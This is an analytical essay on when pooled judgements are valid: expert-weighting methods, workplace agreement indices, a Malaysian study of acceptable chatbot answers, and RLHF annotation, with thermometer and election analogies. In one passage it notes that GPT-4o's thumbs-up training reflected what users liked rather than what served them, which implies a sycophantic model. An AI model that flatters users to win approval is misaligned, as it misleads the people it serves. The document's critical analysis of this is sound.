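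Pooled forecasts can also be judged by how close their medians come to the truth, which the formula does not reward. On the Salmonella question, the experts' middle estimates averaged 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true value of 200. Over 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging middle estimates was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, but the pools' errors were 32% and 39% smaller. Most of the benefit came from asking experts about their uncertainty and pooling whole distributions. Weighting the experts by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, apparently on the same questions that had set the weights.

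Evidence from outside the classical model is mixed. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds no clear or consistent benefit from estimated weights over equal ones in forecasts of inflation and exchange rates. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tests performance weights and equal weights against real outcomes, using predictions of Covid-19 cases and deaths in the United States. For deaths, with one method of filling in missing predictions, performance weights improved the pool of computer models but worsened the pool of human forecasts. Another method reversed both results.

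Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, applied a version of the method to language models answering multiple-choice questions. They scored each answer separately, which Cooke advises against. On the harder of two benchmarks, weighting three similarly strong models raised accuracy from 86.0% with equal weights to 88.0%. With seven models of varying quality, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.8%, while the best model alone scored 88.0%. Test questions helped most when the panel contained weak members. But the test questions were a random fifth of the questions in each subject, so skill on them was almost certain to carry over to the rest.

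### Whether skill carries over

The real questions that experts are asked rarely resemble their test questions closely. Analysts usually can't check whether experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real ones, because nobody can observe the real answers in time. Even the cross-validation studies therefore only compare experts' performance on some test questions with their performance on others.

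Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts were more than luck. They took each panel's answers and randomly reassigned them among its members, question by question, 1,000 times. If good scores were luck, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. But in 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, when chance would produce two or three such studies. Some experts were therefore consistently better or worse than others across the test questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the real questions if the differences arose from something peculiar to the test questions.

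One such peculiarity is a surprise that affects several questions at once. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks surged worldwide that year, an expert with sensible intervals could be too low on most of the eight. The calibration score counts these as separate failures because it is calculated as if the questions were independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, although the figure depends on how the dependence is modelled.

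Correcting for this can change the weights a lot. If the ten questions in the earlier example counted as only five, the simplest correction would halve D. The overconfident expert's calibration score would rise to 0.37 and the cautious expert's to 0.79, so the cautious expert's score would be about twice as high instead of more than five times. Yet in Calleo's simulations, forecasts made with corrected weights were no better than those made with the usual ones, because the harsher uncorrected scores mostly penalised experts who really were badly calibrated.

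The data cannot show whether the world was unusual or the experts shared a bias, since either would shift the true answers in the same direction relative to the forecasts. Calleo also points out that randomly splitting related questions leaves the same unexpected shift in both sets. An expert who happened to expect more violence than usual would do well on both sets, and would also stand out from a scrambled panel, without necessarily being more skilled.

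*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens that gives evidence that the scores measure expertise. Teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information. This supports using test questions from the experts' own field, but even within a field, test questions may differ from the real ones. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts answered test questions about past changes in food prices and forecast prices after Britain left the European Union. Someone who knew how much prices normally move could score well on the test and still be far too confident about an unprecedented event.

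Even when the questions are similar, a short test does not reliably identify the best experts. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% intervals catch only 60% of true answers has a 14% chance of beating a perfectly calibrated expert on ten questions, and a 24% chance on five. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, one expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 test questions was removed. The weights were even less stable in a 2018 study of ice sheets. When the researchers calculated them from different sets of 13 of the 16 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. An analyst can therefore have good evidence that testing experts helps on average, but little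 evidence that the top-weighted expert on a particular panel deserves that weight.

### Where there is no answer to look up

The method suits quantities such as sea levels and infection rates because somebody can measure similar quantities and score the experts' estimates against them. There is no such measurement of how harmful a cruel joke about a grieving colleague is. A developer could write an answer key, as with gold-standard items in annotation, but weights based on it would favour annotators who share the developer's values. That makes sense only if the annotators' job is to apply the developer's judgement.

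Leaving people out also has a different effect when the question is about values. A volcano forecast is no worse for giving an expert no weight if the others know more, but giving an annotator no weight on a question of values excludes that person's view from the result, however well the remaining annotators answer.

Some questions about values have factual counterparts. A survey can establish what share of Americans would rate a request above 50 for harm, so a developer could weight people by how well they predict that share. But this tests knowledge of other people's opinions. Someone with very unusual values might predict the survey perfectly, while someone with typical values might predict it badly because they assume that everyone else disagrees with them. The weights would help forecast public opinion, but skill at that forecast is no reason to count a person's own values more.

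Judgements of harm often mix the two kinds of question. When people judge a chatbot's answer about household chemicals, for example, a developer could test how well they estimate the number of poisonings a given mixture causes each year. The developer could then give the best estimators' views more weight on how likely an injury is. Their scores would not justify giving their views more weight on how much risk of injury is acceptable for the sake of a useful answer.

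## Group scores: workplace ratings and acceptable answers in Malaysia

When five employees rate how seriously their team takes safety, there is no known answer to check their ratings against. Organisational psychologists often average such ratings to measure a team's "climate", or how its members perceive their workplace, but they usually have to show first that the members agree. This requirement tests the group rather than any one person. If one employee honestly reports that the team neglects safety and another honestly reports the opposite, both judgements are valid, but their average describes a view that neither holds.

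### An index of agreement

The usual index is r_wg. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, developed it from a 1970 formula by R. H. Finn, and it became standard after they published the work as a journal article in 1984. It compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random answers would have:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

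If random answers spread evenly over A options, their variance is (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Suppose a team gives ratings of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The variance is 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Another team gives 5, 5, 1, 1 and 3. The variance is 4 and r_wg is −1, because these ratings vary more than random ones would.

James and colleagues advise replacing negative values of the index with zero. This discards useful information, since a team split into two camps then gets the same score as a team that answered at random. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) describes later versions of the index that keep the negative values and treat them as a sign of clusters at opposite ends of the scale.

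By convention, researchers may average a team's ratings if r_wg is at least 0.70. O'Neill traces this threshold to little more than a phone call in 1987. People have defended it by analogy with a common standard for reliability, but reliability in that sense means consistency, whereas r_wg measures agreement. Two raters can be perfectly consistent without ever agreeing, as when one gives three teams 1, 2 and 3 and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5.

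The threshold is also easier to reach when a study has fewer raters or more questionnaire items. On a five-point scale, five people answering at random reach 0.70 about 6% of the time, and three people about 23% of the time. For questionnaires with several items, researchers often use a version of the index that rises with the number of items. If the variance on each item is 1.5, three quarters of what random answers would produce, the index is 0.25 for one item, 0.40 for two and 0.77 for ten. A ten-item questionnaire can therefore reach 0.70 even when the ratings on every item are nearly random.

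### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Employees may rate their team generously because they fear that their manager will see the answers. Their ratings then cluster near the top of the scale, and r_wg counts the clustering as agreement. James and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the evenly spread random answers with the answers one would expect from biased raters who had no real agreement. Using their distributions, the ratings 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 give these results:

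| Answers expected without real agreement | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Slightly lenient | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| Clustered around the middle | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Moderately lenient | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Strongly lenient | 0.44 | −0.14 |

The ratings pass the 0.70 threshold only under the first assumption. They can't show which assumption is right, because frightened employees may give the same high ratings as a team that really is careful about safety. James and colleagues advise looking for other evidence, such as objective records or independent observers' judgements.

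Researchers seldom discuss this choice. Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, examined 440 calculations of the index from 111 published studies and found that 76% did not state which distribution the researchers had assumed. They then recalculated the index where they saw at least one reason to suspect a shared bias, assuming an even distribution had been used where none was stated. Of the values that had passed 0.70, 34% would have failed if the bias was slight leniency and 80% if it was strong leniency. The assumption therefore matters a great deal, but the recalculation can't establish how many of the studies were wrong, because the most common reason for suspicion was the raters' training or motivation, which makes a bias possible without showing that there was one.

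Meyer and colleagues use the term "meaningless agreement" for values that pass the threshold because of such biases. They also point out a conflict of interest, since the researcher who chooses the distribution usually wants to find agreement. O'Neill recommends reporting several indices and weighing them together with evidence of validity, instead of treating one threshold as pass or fail.

James and colleagues state explicitly that agreement cannot replace validity. They write that every use of their index presupposes earlier research showing that the questions measure the intended construct. For this kind of score, their position is close to the priority claim, since researchers must establish validity first, then check agreement, then average the ratings.

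### What a team's score can represent

Not every group score needs agreement. Chan (1998), in *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*, distinguishes five "composition models", which specify how a construct measured in individuals relates to one that describes their group. Four of them can be applied to safety ratings like this:

| Model | What the team's score represents | What needs checking |
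|---|---|---|
| Additive | The average of members' views, however much they differ | Whether the average is valid, for example whether it predicts accidents |
| Direct consensus | A view of safety that members share | Agreement, and the validity of the average |
| Referent-shift consensus | A shared belief about how colleagues see safety | Agreement on the reworded question, and the validity of the average |
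| Dispersion | How strongly members share a view | Whether there are separate camps, and the validity of the measure of spread |

The fifth, the process model, compares how something develops in a person and in a group, and it has no simple formula for pooling.

The same ratings can therefore be adequate for one score and useless for another. The team that gave 5, 5, 1, 1 and 3 has an average of 3, which is a legitimate additive score. The team has no shared view of safety, so under a consensus model the average represents nothing. Under a dispersion model, the researcher wants to measure the disagreement itself.

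Even valid answers can produce an invalid group score. Chan distinguishes "I am confident that I can perform this task" from "I am confident that my team can perform this task". Five surgeons may each be rightly confident in their own skill but doubt that they can work together. Averaging their answers to the first statement measures their confidence as individuals, so reporting the average as their confidence in the team would be a mistake. Checking each surgeon's answer would not reveal this mistake, because the answers themselves are valid.

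Some checks also have to come after pooling. To test an additive score, a researcher might average each organisation's ratings and see whether the averages predict performance. Comparing averages can also show whether the researcher has chosen the right group. If average ratings differ between companies but not between departments of the same company, Chan takes this as evidence for a company climate and against separate departmental ones.

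Chan also distinguishes low agreement from high disagreement. A team whose ratings are scattered across the scale has no common view. If the day shift gives 5 and the night shift gives 1, the team has two strong views, and it makes more sense to score the shifts separately. A large variance might also mean that the item lacks measurement invariance. In Chan's example, the same item measures attention to safety in one group and respect for authority in another. He therefore advises researchers to test for invariance, where possible, before comparing how much groups disagree.

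### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that pooling itself can destroy validity when people accept more than one answer. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either date may be acceptable, depending on which event someone has in mind. If a developer keeps only the most popular answer, the result no longer shows that the other was acceptable.

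To test how common this is, Chua and colleagues collected judgements from 20 Malaysians on 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each answered every prompt, and three participants judged each answer acceptable or unacceptable and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers or none. The researchers told them that there was no single correct answer and asked for their personal judgement.

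Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three judges. Choosing a single winner would discard at least one of these answers. Chua and colleagues call the discarded answers "hidden consensus".

Their formal argument is that if a prompt has several valid answers, a rule that returns only one cannot represent them all. The result measures which answer the most people accepted, even if the developer presents it as a measure of what people find acceptable. Validating the individual judgements would not solve this problem, because it arises however good they are.

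Whether the loss matters depends on how the developer uses the result. A developer who needs one inoffensive chatbot reply can safely use an answer that everybody accepted. But describing that answer as the Malaysian view misrepresents the judgements, because participants also accepted other answers. In Chan's terms, the share of people who accept an answer is an additive score, which does not require agreement, whereas "the Malaysian view" is a consensus score, which does.

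### What chance would produce

Participants accepted most of the answers they saw, and that alone would produce many prompts with more than one popular answer. The 79% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Malaysians recognise several valid answers to the same question.

Suppose that every judge accepts every answer with a probability of 0.65, regardless of its content and of what the other judges think. The chance that at least two of the three judges accept a given answer is

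3 × 0.65² − 2 × 0.65³ ≈ 0.718

The same formula then gives the chance that at least two of the three answers get a majority:

3 × 0.718² − 2 × 0.718³ ≈ 0.806

Chance would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and Chua and colleagues found 85. Another useful comparison is the opposite extreme, in which 65% of answers are acceptable to everyone and the rest to no one, so the judges always agree.

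| Number of prompts, out of 107 | Found | If judges decide independently | If judges always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two answers accepted by a majority | 85 | 86 | 77 |
| At least two answers accepted by all three judges | 23 | 20 | 77 |
| No single answer with the most acceptances | 44 | 49 | 81 |

The headline figure would be similar whether the judges agreed completely or not at all, so it is weak evidence of consensus. The other two rows are more informative, and both are close to what independent judges would produce. Knowing that one participant accepted an answer seems to have helped little in predicting whether another would, so "consensus" is a doubtful name for the pattern.

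These results do not show that participants answered carelessly, because people who judge by different but well-founded standards may also accept answers independently of one another. Chua and colleagues believe this is roughly what happened, but three easy-going people who accept anything that sounds reasonable would produce the same figures.

The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does for r_wg. If judges accepted answers by tossing a fair coin, only half of the prompts would have two or more majority-accepted answers, and 79% would look impressive. Compared with judges who accept answers at random 65% of the time, the result is unremarkable. As with the safety ratings, we cannot tell from the judgements whether the acceptance rate is high because the answers are good or because the judges are lenient.

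Chua and colleagues checked whether participants were accepting answers indiscriminately. For each participant, they calculated the share of accepted answers that a majority also accepted. The shares ranged from 71% to 100% and were not noticeably lower for participants who accepted more answers (a correlation of −0.09). They conclude that the more generous participants were not simply accepting poor answers.

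But this check would give much the same result if everybody had accepted answers at random. A participant's own vote counts towards the majority, so an answer they accept needs only one more vote from the other two judges. If each of those judges accepts 65% of answers, the chance of at least one more vote is 1 − 0.35², or about 88%. This chance doesn't depend on how many answers the participant accepts, so there would be no clear correlation even if participants chose at random.

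### How ties produce a winner

Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner exaggerates that winner's lead. They labelled the three answers to each prompt A, B and C, by the model that wrote them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the answer won | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts on which a majority accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Total acceptances, out of 321 | 212 | 220 | 193 |

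Participants accepted B slightly more often than A, but A seems far ahead if one counts only wins. On 44 of the 107 prompts, answers tied for the most acceptances, so the researchers needed a rule for breaking ties, and they do not say which rule they used.

The results are almost exactly what one would expect if ties went to the earlier letter. If judges accept A, B and C independently at the rates in the table, that rule would give A about 58 wins, B about 35 and C about 14. Settling ties at random would give them about 37, 41 and 29. Most of A's lead therefore probably comes from the order of the letters rather than from what participants thought of the answers.

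This supports Chua and colleagues' general argument in a way they do not mention, because it suggests that the pooling rule added a preference for A that the participants had not expressed. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because a Bradley–Terry reward model gives two answers the same reward if annotators are evenly split between them, and so does not break ties alphabetically. Chua and colleagues say they did not set out to simulate a full RLHF pipeline.

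### The written reasons

Participants' explanations could help show whether they accepted more than one answer because several points of view were valid or because they were lenient. Chua and colleagues give four examples of answers that a majority accepted but that lost to another answer. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three judges accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it was balanced and offered realistic options. In another example, people accepted an answer that interpreted a village proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult.

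These reasons refer to the content of the answers, so at least some participants read the answers and had grounds for accepting them. The proverb is the better example, because the discarded answer offers a cultural interpretation that someone who saw only the winning advice might miss. The Gaza example is less convincing, because a lenient judge could call almost any competent answer "balanced" or "realistic". Those words do not show that the judge applied a different standard from the one that favoured the winner.

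Four examples cannot show how common either case was, and Chua and colleagues describe them as illustrative. Reasons written after a choice also need some caution, since people in Wu's swapping experiment sometimes gave sincere reasons for choosing an answer they had rejected. Having readers classify the reasons for all 963 judgements, without seeing which answers had won, would be more informative. If different points of view explain the results, people who accepted different answers to the same prompt should mention different considerations.

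Including some deliberately poor answers would test directly for leniency. If participants accepted those nearly as often as the others, the 65% rate would mean very little. Removing answers that say much the same thing would also help, because someone who accepts two versions of the same cautious answer has accepted only one point of view. Chua and colleagues had asked the models to agree, disagree or stay neutral, but on sensitive subjects the answers sometimes drifted towards similar cautious positions.

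Forcing participants to choose one answer would not solve the problem. Chua and colleagues point out that a forced choice always produces a winner, even if the participant finds every answer acceptable. This can hide the fact that several answers are valid. Their own format avoids this, but it lets each participant decide how good an answer must be to count as acceptable, which can exaggerate the number of valid answers.

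### Whose judgements, and of what

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works on how models should handle human disagreement. They argue that any claim of success must state what the model is supposed to do and whose judgements define success. A model might be meant to present the range of views that people support, to follow one specified point of view, or to give each answer as often as a population does. Evidence that a model meets one aim doesn't show that it meets another.

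For the first aim, they separate coverage from validity. Coverage is the share of supported views that the model presents, and validity is the share of presented views that people support. Suppose people support two of the three answers to a prompt. A model that gives only the most supported answer has 100% validity but 50% coverage, while a model that gives all three has 100% coverage but 67% validity. Lenient judges would spoil this comparison, because if they accept all three answers, a model that gives all three scores 100% on both measures.

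A pooled score can also match a whole population while being wrong about every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a population split into two equal groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of the population prefers A. Its score would be a valid estimate for the population but would badly mislead anyone who used it to describe either group.

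Checking the groups separately requires enough people in each. Of the 20 participants in the Malaysian study, nine were Chinese, five Malay and two Indian, and the other four each came from a different indigenous group. Chua and colleagues say the sample cannot be used to estimate opinion in Malaysia, and they did not match judges to prompts by background. A question about Sabah may therefore have gone to three people with no connection to the state. They suggest that this lack of matching probably makes 79% an underestimate, because people from outside a community may reject answers that its members would accept. But outsiders might also accept an answer because they don't notice what is wrong with it, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

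Finally, participants could accept only views that appeared in one of the three answers. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a dataset can include a diverse group of people while giving them a narrow range of opinions to choose from. If all three models had given 1957 as the date of independence, even a representative panel could not have shown that 1963 was also acceptable to many people.

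## What could justify putting validity first

Cooke's analysts test experts before using their forecasts, but the anthropologists in Guatemala had to pool their informants' answers to find out whether there was a shared belief to measure. Whether the anthropologists worked in the wrong order depends on what "validity comes first" means, which can be understood in at least four ways.

### Four readings of the claim

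Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A over answer B, and a developer concludes that most of them prefer A.

| Reading | Claim |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | The conclusion can be true only if the annotators have preferences |
| Evidential | The developer has good reason to believe the conclusion only with good reason to think that the choices express preferences |
| Procedural | The developer should check the choices before counting them |
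| Economic | The developer should pay for checks before paying for better ways to pool the choices |

The conceptual reading is hard to deny, because nobody can prefer A without having a preference. The evidential reading is usually right too, but the result can also be a reason to trust the inputs. If a panel's pooled forecasts keep coming true, an analyst has good reason to trust its next pooled forecast without knowing anything about the individual members.

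Neither reading determines when the developer should check validity. Examiners who conclude from a test that a student knows algebra assume that the questions tested algebra. But if they discover after adding up the marks that question 7 had a misprint, they can drop it and add up the marks again. The procedural reading therefore needs the further premise that a late check can no longer correct the result. That may be true if the developer has deleted the individual answers or released the model, or if the person checking has seen the result and wants to keep it.

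The economic reading needs facts about costs, since money spent on checks could pay for more judges. Take the formula for the error of an average, with ratings that cost $1 each and individual errors of 30 points. Suppose a check costs $100 and removes a shared error of 10 points if there is one. With a budget of B dollars and a probability P that the shared error exists, the expected squared error is 100P + 900/B without the check and 900/(B − 100) with it. The check is the better purchase above these budgets:

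| Chance of a 10-point shared error | Budget above which the check is better |
|---|---|
| Certain | $108 |
| 1 in 10 | $157 |
| 1 in 100 | $354 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |

The economic reading can therefore be wrong for a small project and right for a large one, even if a shared error is unlikely. But the calculation assumes a check that can find the error, and simply repeating items can't do that. It also compares the check only with collecting more ratings. Better pooling can remove a shared error too, for example through a statistical model that corrects for the position of the answers.

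Checks that can find shared errors tend to be expensive. Thomas and colleagues describe a "gold" assessor of search results as someone who knows the topic and had the need that prompted the search. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, comes close to this by having the people who write the search topics also judge the results. One set of judgements takes six contractors two to four weeks and typically covers only a few tens of searches. Evaluators who want more judgements usually turn to cheaper assessors who never had the need behind the search.

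Links between pages are extremely useful for web search, but several teams that tested them in an early TREC evaluation concluded that they were at best no help. The tasks and the definition of relevance did not reflect how people used the web. Hiring more assessors to apply the same definition would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### What has to exist before anyone can measure it

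The strongest support for the conceptual reading comes from Borsboom and colleagues, whose definition of validity requires that the attribute exists and causes differences in the results. They also want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. For annotation, this favours asking people how they reached an answer over checking whether their answers correlate with something else.

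On this definition, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has checked it. A bathroom scale can read two kilos too high before its owner notices. The definition therefore specifies what must be true for a result to be a measurement, but not when someone must establish that it is true.

It also leaves open whose attribute is being measured. In the Guatemalan study, the attribute was a belief shared by a town, and individual informants could be wrong about it without making the pooled answer invalid. Preferences raise a similar question about time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that on many subjects people's values do not exist before someone asks, so developers are aiming at something that changes. A preference that forms during the task may exist by the time the annotator clicks, and may cause the click. The choice could then be a valid measure of what the annotator wanted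 at that moment but a poor measure of what they will want next month.

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, the psychologist Joel Michell (1997) divides measurement into two tasks. The first is to find out by experiment whether an attribute is quantitative, which means roughly that its amounts add up as lengths do. The second is to devise ways of measuring it. Michell calls the first task "logically prior", the phrase that Ghafouri and colleagues use about validity, and regards measurement without it as speculation at best. Most psychologists skip this task, in Michell's view, because they define measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Numbering houses would count as measurement under this definition. Of 44 definitions that Michell found in the books of one university library, 39 had this form.

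The issue affects which averages of harm ratings make sense. Suppose three people rate one request 50, 50 and 50, and another 20, 20 and 95. The first has the higher mean, 50 against 45. But if the ratings show only which request is more harmful, not by how much, we could square them all and divide by 100 without losing information. The ratings become 25, 25 and 25 for the first request and 4, 4 and about 90 for the second. Now the second has the higher mean, about 33 against 25.

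Harm may well be an attribute of this kind. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) gives the example of prison security, where each higher level might depend on a different sort of precaution. The levels would be ordered, but the steps between them would have no common unit. Likewise, the increase in harm from a rude joke to a financial scam may have little in common with the increase from a scam to a poisoning.

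An analyst who is unsure can avoid the problem by using medians. In the example, the first request has the higher median both before and after squaring. The analyst therefore has to settle Michell's question before pooling only if the pooling method depends on the answer.

Researchers can test some of the structure in one person at a time. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* applies Michell's order of work to ratings of motivation, so researchers should test for transitivity before they try to measure anything. Transitivity means that if one level is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is above the third. A developer could run the same test on each annotator's choices before pooling them. The results would need careful reading, though, because under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator for whom A is worth 1 more than B, and B is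 worth 1 more than C, will still produce a cycle about 13% of the time by chance.

According to *What are we really measuring?*, psychologists have largely ignored Michell's criticism rather than refuted it. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, the philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi replies that Michell's argument relies on a description of psychological attributes that researchers who hope to measure them need not accept, although those researchers still have a great deal to prove. Even if Michell is right, his argument is about the structure of the attribute and gives no reason to check whether each annotator has a preference.

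The case for checking annotators rests more on what a developer should do next. Missing preferences, faulty questions and real disagreement call for different remedies, and any of them can produce a 60/40 split. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a single model of noise would not separate answers that carry no information about values from answers that carry some as long as the wording stays the same. The developer therefore has a good reason to find the cause before choosing a remedy, but can count the choices first. The count may help to show where to look, since a pair that splits 60 to 40 probably deserves attention sooner than one that splits 99 to 1, although a shared error can also produce a near-unanimous result.

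### Validity as a property of conclusions

Much of educational testing follows a different tradition, in which "valid" describes what people conclude from scores and do with them. Samuel Messick, a leading figure in this tradition, treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support those conclusions and actions. His *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) adds that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can strengthen or undermine it. If so, nobody can finish establishing validity before pooling, because later findings can still change the assessment.

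Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, proposed setting out the whole argument from people's responses to the final use of the scores, and then judging each step. For a reward model, the steps might be:

1. Annotators clicked on the answer they meant to choose.
2. Their choices express preferences about the answers.
3. The pooled choices represent what the annotators as a group prefer.
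4. Users would prefer the same answers.
5. Giving users the answers they prefer serves them well.

Step 3 pools the judgements, so checking the inputs covers only steps 1 and 2. The thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o probably showed what users liked, so in that case the argument failed at step 5.

This also suggests a better rule for spending money than "validity first". Suppose four of the steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the fifth has a 50% chance, and the chances are independent. The whole argument then has a 33% chance of being right. Making the doubtful step certain would raise this to 66%, while making one of the others certain would raise it only to 36%. If the repairs cost the same, the money should therefore go to the weakest step, which may come before or after pooling.

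Messick and Borsboom disagree about what "valid" describes, but this matters less once the conclusion is specific. If a developer concludes that most annotators prefer A, someone in Messick's tradition would also want evidence that preferences produced the choices. That evidence is unnecessary if the developer concludes only that annotators click on A more often. The evidence needed depends on the conclusion, and Shepard (2016) likewise recommends organising validation research around particular uses of a test.

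### Defining the construct

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They say repeatedly that researchers must state and test their assumptions before using the resulting measurements. Wallach and colleagues say the same about evaluations of AI systems. Both papers therefore allow the checks to come after judgements are aggregated, as long as they come before the results are used.

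*Measurement and Fairness* discusses models that choose patients for extra care in the United States. The designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the cost of care to represent need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients that one model selected were Black. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the fault by comparing the model's results with patients' race and health, which they could do only once the model existed.

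Someone might have predicted the problem much earlier by asking what makes one patient's care cost more than another's. Asking this takes little effort and no data, which is a reason to define the construct, and compare the definition with what the data record, before collecting or pooling anything.

Wallach and colleagues show how much work a definition can involve. To measure how much an AI system's outputs demean social groups, researchers might first choose the groups, then list patterns that demean them, such as comparing people to animals or a disease. Annotators would count these patterns in each output. Because the definition is separate from the annotation instructions, members of the affected groups can object to it without technical knowledge. A colleague might also notice that the list omits common slurs.

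The procedural reading is most convincing here. If annotators have to define "harmful" for themselves, a developer may be unable to find out later what they decided. A vague definition can thus cause damage that no later check repairs. Still, Wallach and colleagues expect researchers to revise the definition when practical difficulties arise, and they recommend pilot studies to uncover ambiguities. A pilot usually involves collecting and comparing some judgements, so a little early pooling may improve the definition itself.

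### Thermometers without a trusted standard

A strict rule that validity must come first would have made it difficult to invent the thermometer. *NYU's Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes, summarises a book on this history by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang. Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. One early scale used snow and a candle flame, and another used the most severe cold of winter. But one needs a thermometer to find out whether every severe winter is equally cold. According to the notes, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman still kept a separate standard.

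Boiling water was a better choice, but it does not always boil at quite the same temperature. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes how the Royal Society in London set up a committee in 1776 to deal with the problem.

Agreeing on the fixed points did not settle what happened between them. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings even though their makers had marked them all to agree at 0 and 100:

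| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaging the three readings would not have helped. When the mercury showed 50, the mean was 40, but nobody had reason to think that 40 was the temperature. Nor could anyone check which liquid expanded evenly as it warmed, because that required already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

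In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, as they should if that type is accurate. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not always agree, while air thermometers did much better. This was a test of reliability, so the results could count against mercury thermometers but could not prove that air thermometers were accurate.

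Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains it, researchers begin from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. Sherry's *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* traces how temperature went from a comparison of hotter and colder to an undisputed quantity. No single test justified the change. According to Larroulet Philippi's summary, confidence grew as scientists related temperature to other quantities, shielded their instruments from disturbances such as air pressure, and made approximately correct predictions.

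This history is strong evidence against the procedural reading as a general rule, but weaker evidence that pooled human judgements will improve in the same way. Physicists could repeat an experiment as often as they liked, and publishing a figure for the boiling point did not change it. But people who use a chatbot every day may come to like its style, so later ratings could seem to confirm a reward model that had helped to shape them. Iteration also depends on results that can contradict the starting point. Such results are less likely when a trial relies on the same kind of rating as the training, as OpenAI's partly did for GPT-4o.

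The thermometer makers also started with some information about heat, though it was poor. People can feel that boiling water is hotter than snow, and the first instruments' readings roughly matched what they felt.

### Votes that count because of who casts them

Sometimes judgements are pooled to make a decision, not to measure anything. An election decides who takes office even if many voters have no settled opinion, and a losing candidate cannot overturn the result by showing that a tenth of the voters would have chosen differently a week later. Under Coyne's authority model, annotators might have a similar standing to voters.

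A gold assessor's standing differs from a voter's. Thomas and colleagues also choose gold assessors for who they are, but because the person who needed the information is well placed to judge whether a page provided it. They accept that such people make mistakes. A gold judgement is evidence that better evidence could overrule, whereas a valid vote is part of what makes the outcome binding.

Authority removes the need to show that voters have stable preferences, but some checks are still necessary. If a confusing ballot paper leads people to mark the wrong name, the count doesn't record the votes they meant to cast. Officials also have to establish who may vote. There are good reasons to check both the ballot paper and eligibility before counting, since secret ballots are hard to trace to individuals and a dispute about eligibility is harder to settle fairly once everyone knows which side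 it would help. So the procedural reading can hold for votes even where the conceptual one, which requires preferences, does not apply.

### A weaker requirement

Most of these objections are compatible with a weaker rule, under which anyone relying on a pooled result first needs grounds to think that the judgements carry some signal about the construct and that their shared error is small. These grounds are needed before the result is used rather than before the judgements are pooled, and imperfect judgements can still produce a useful result.

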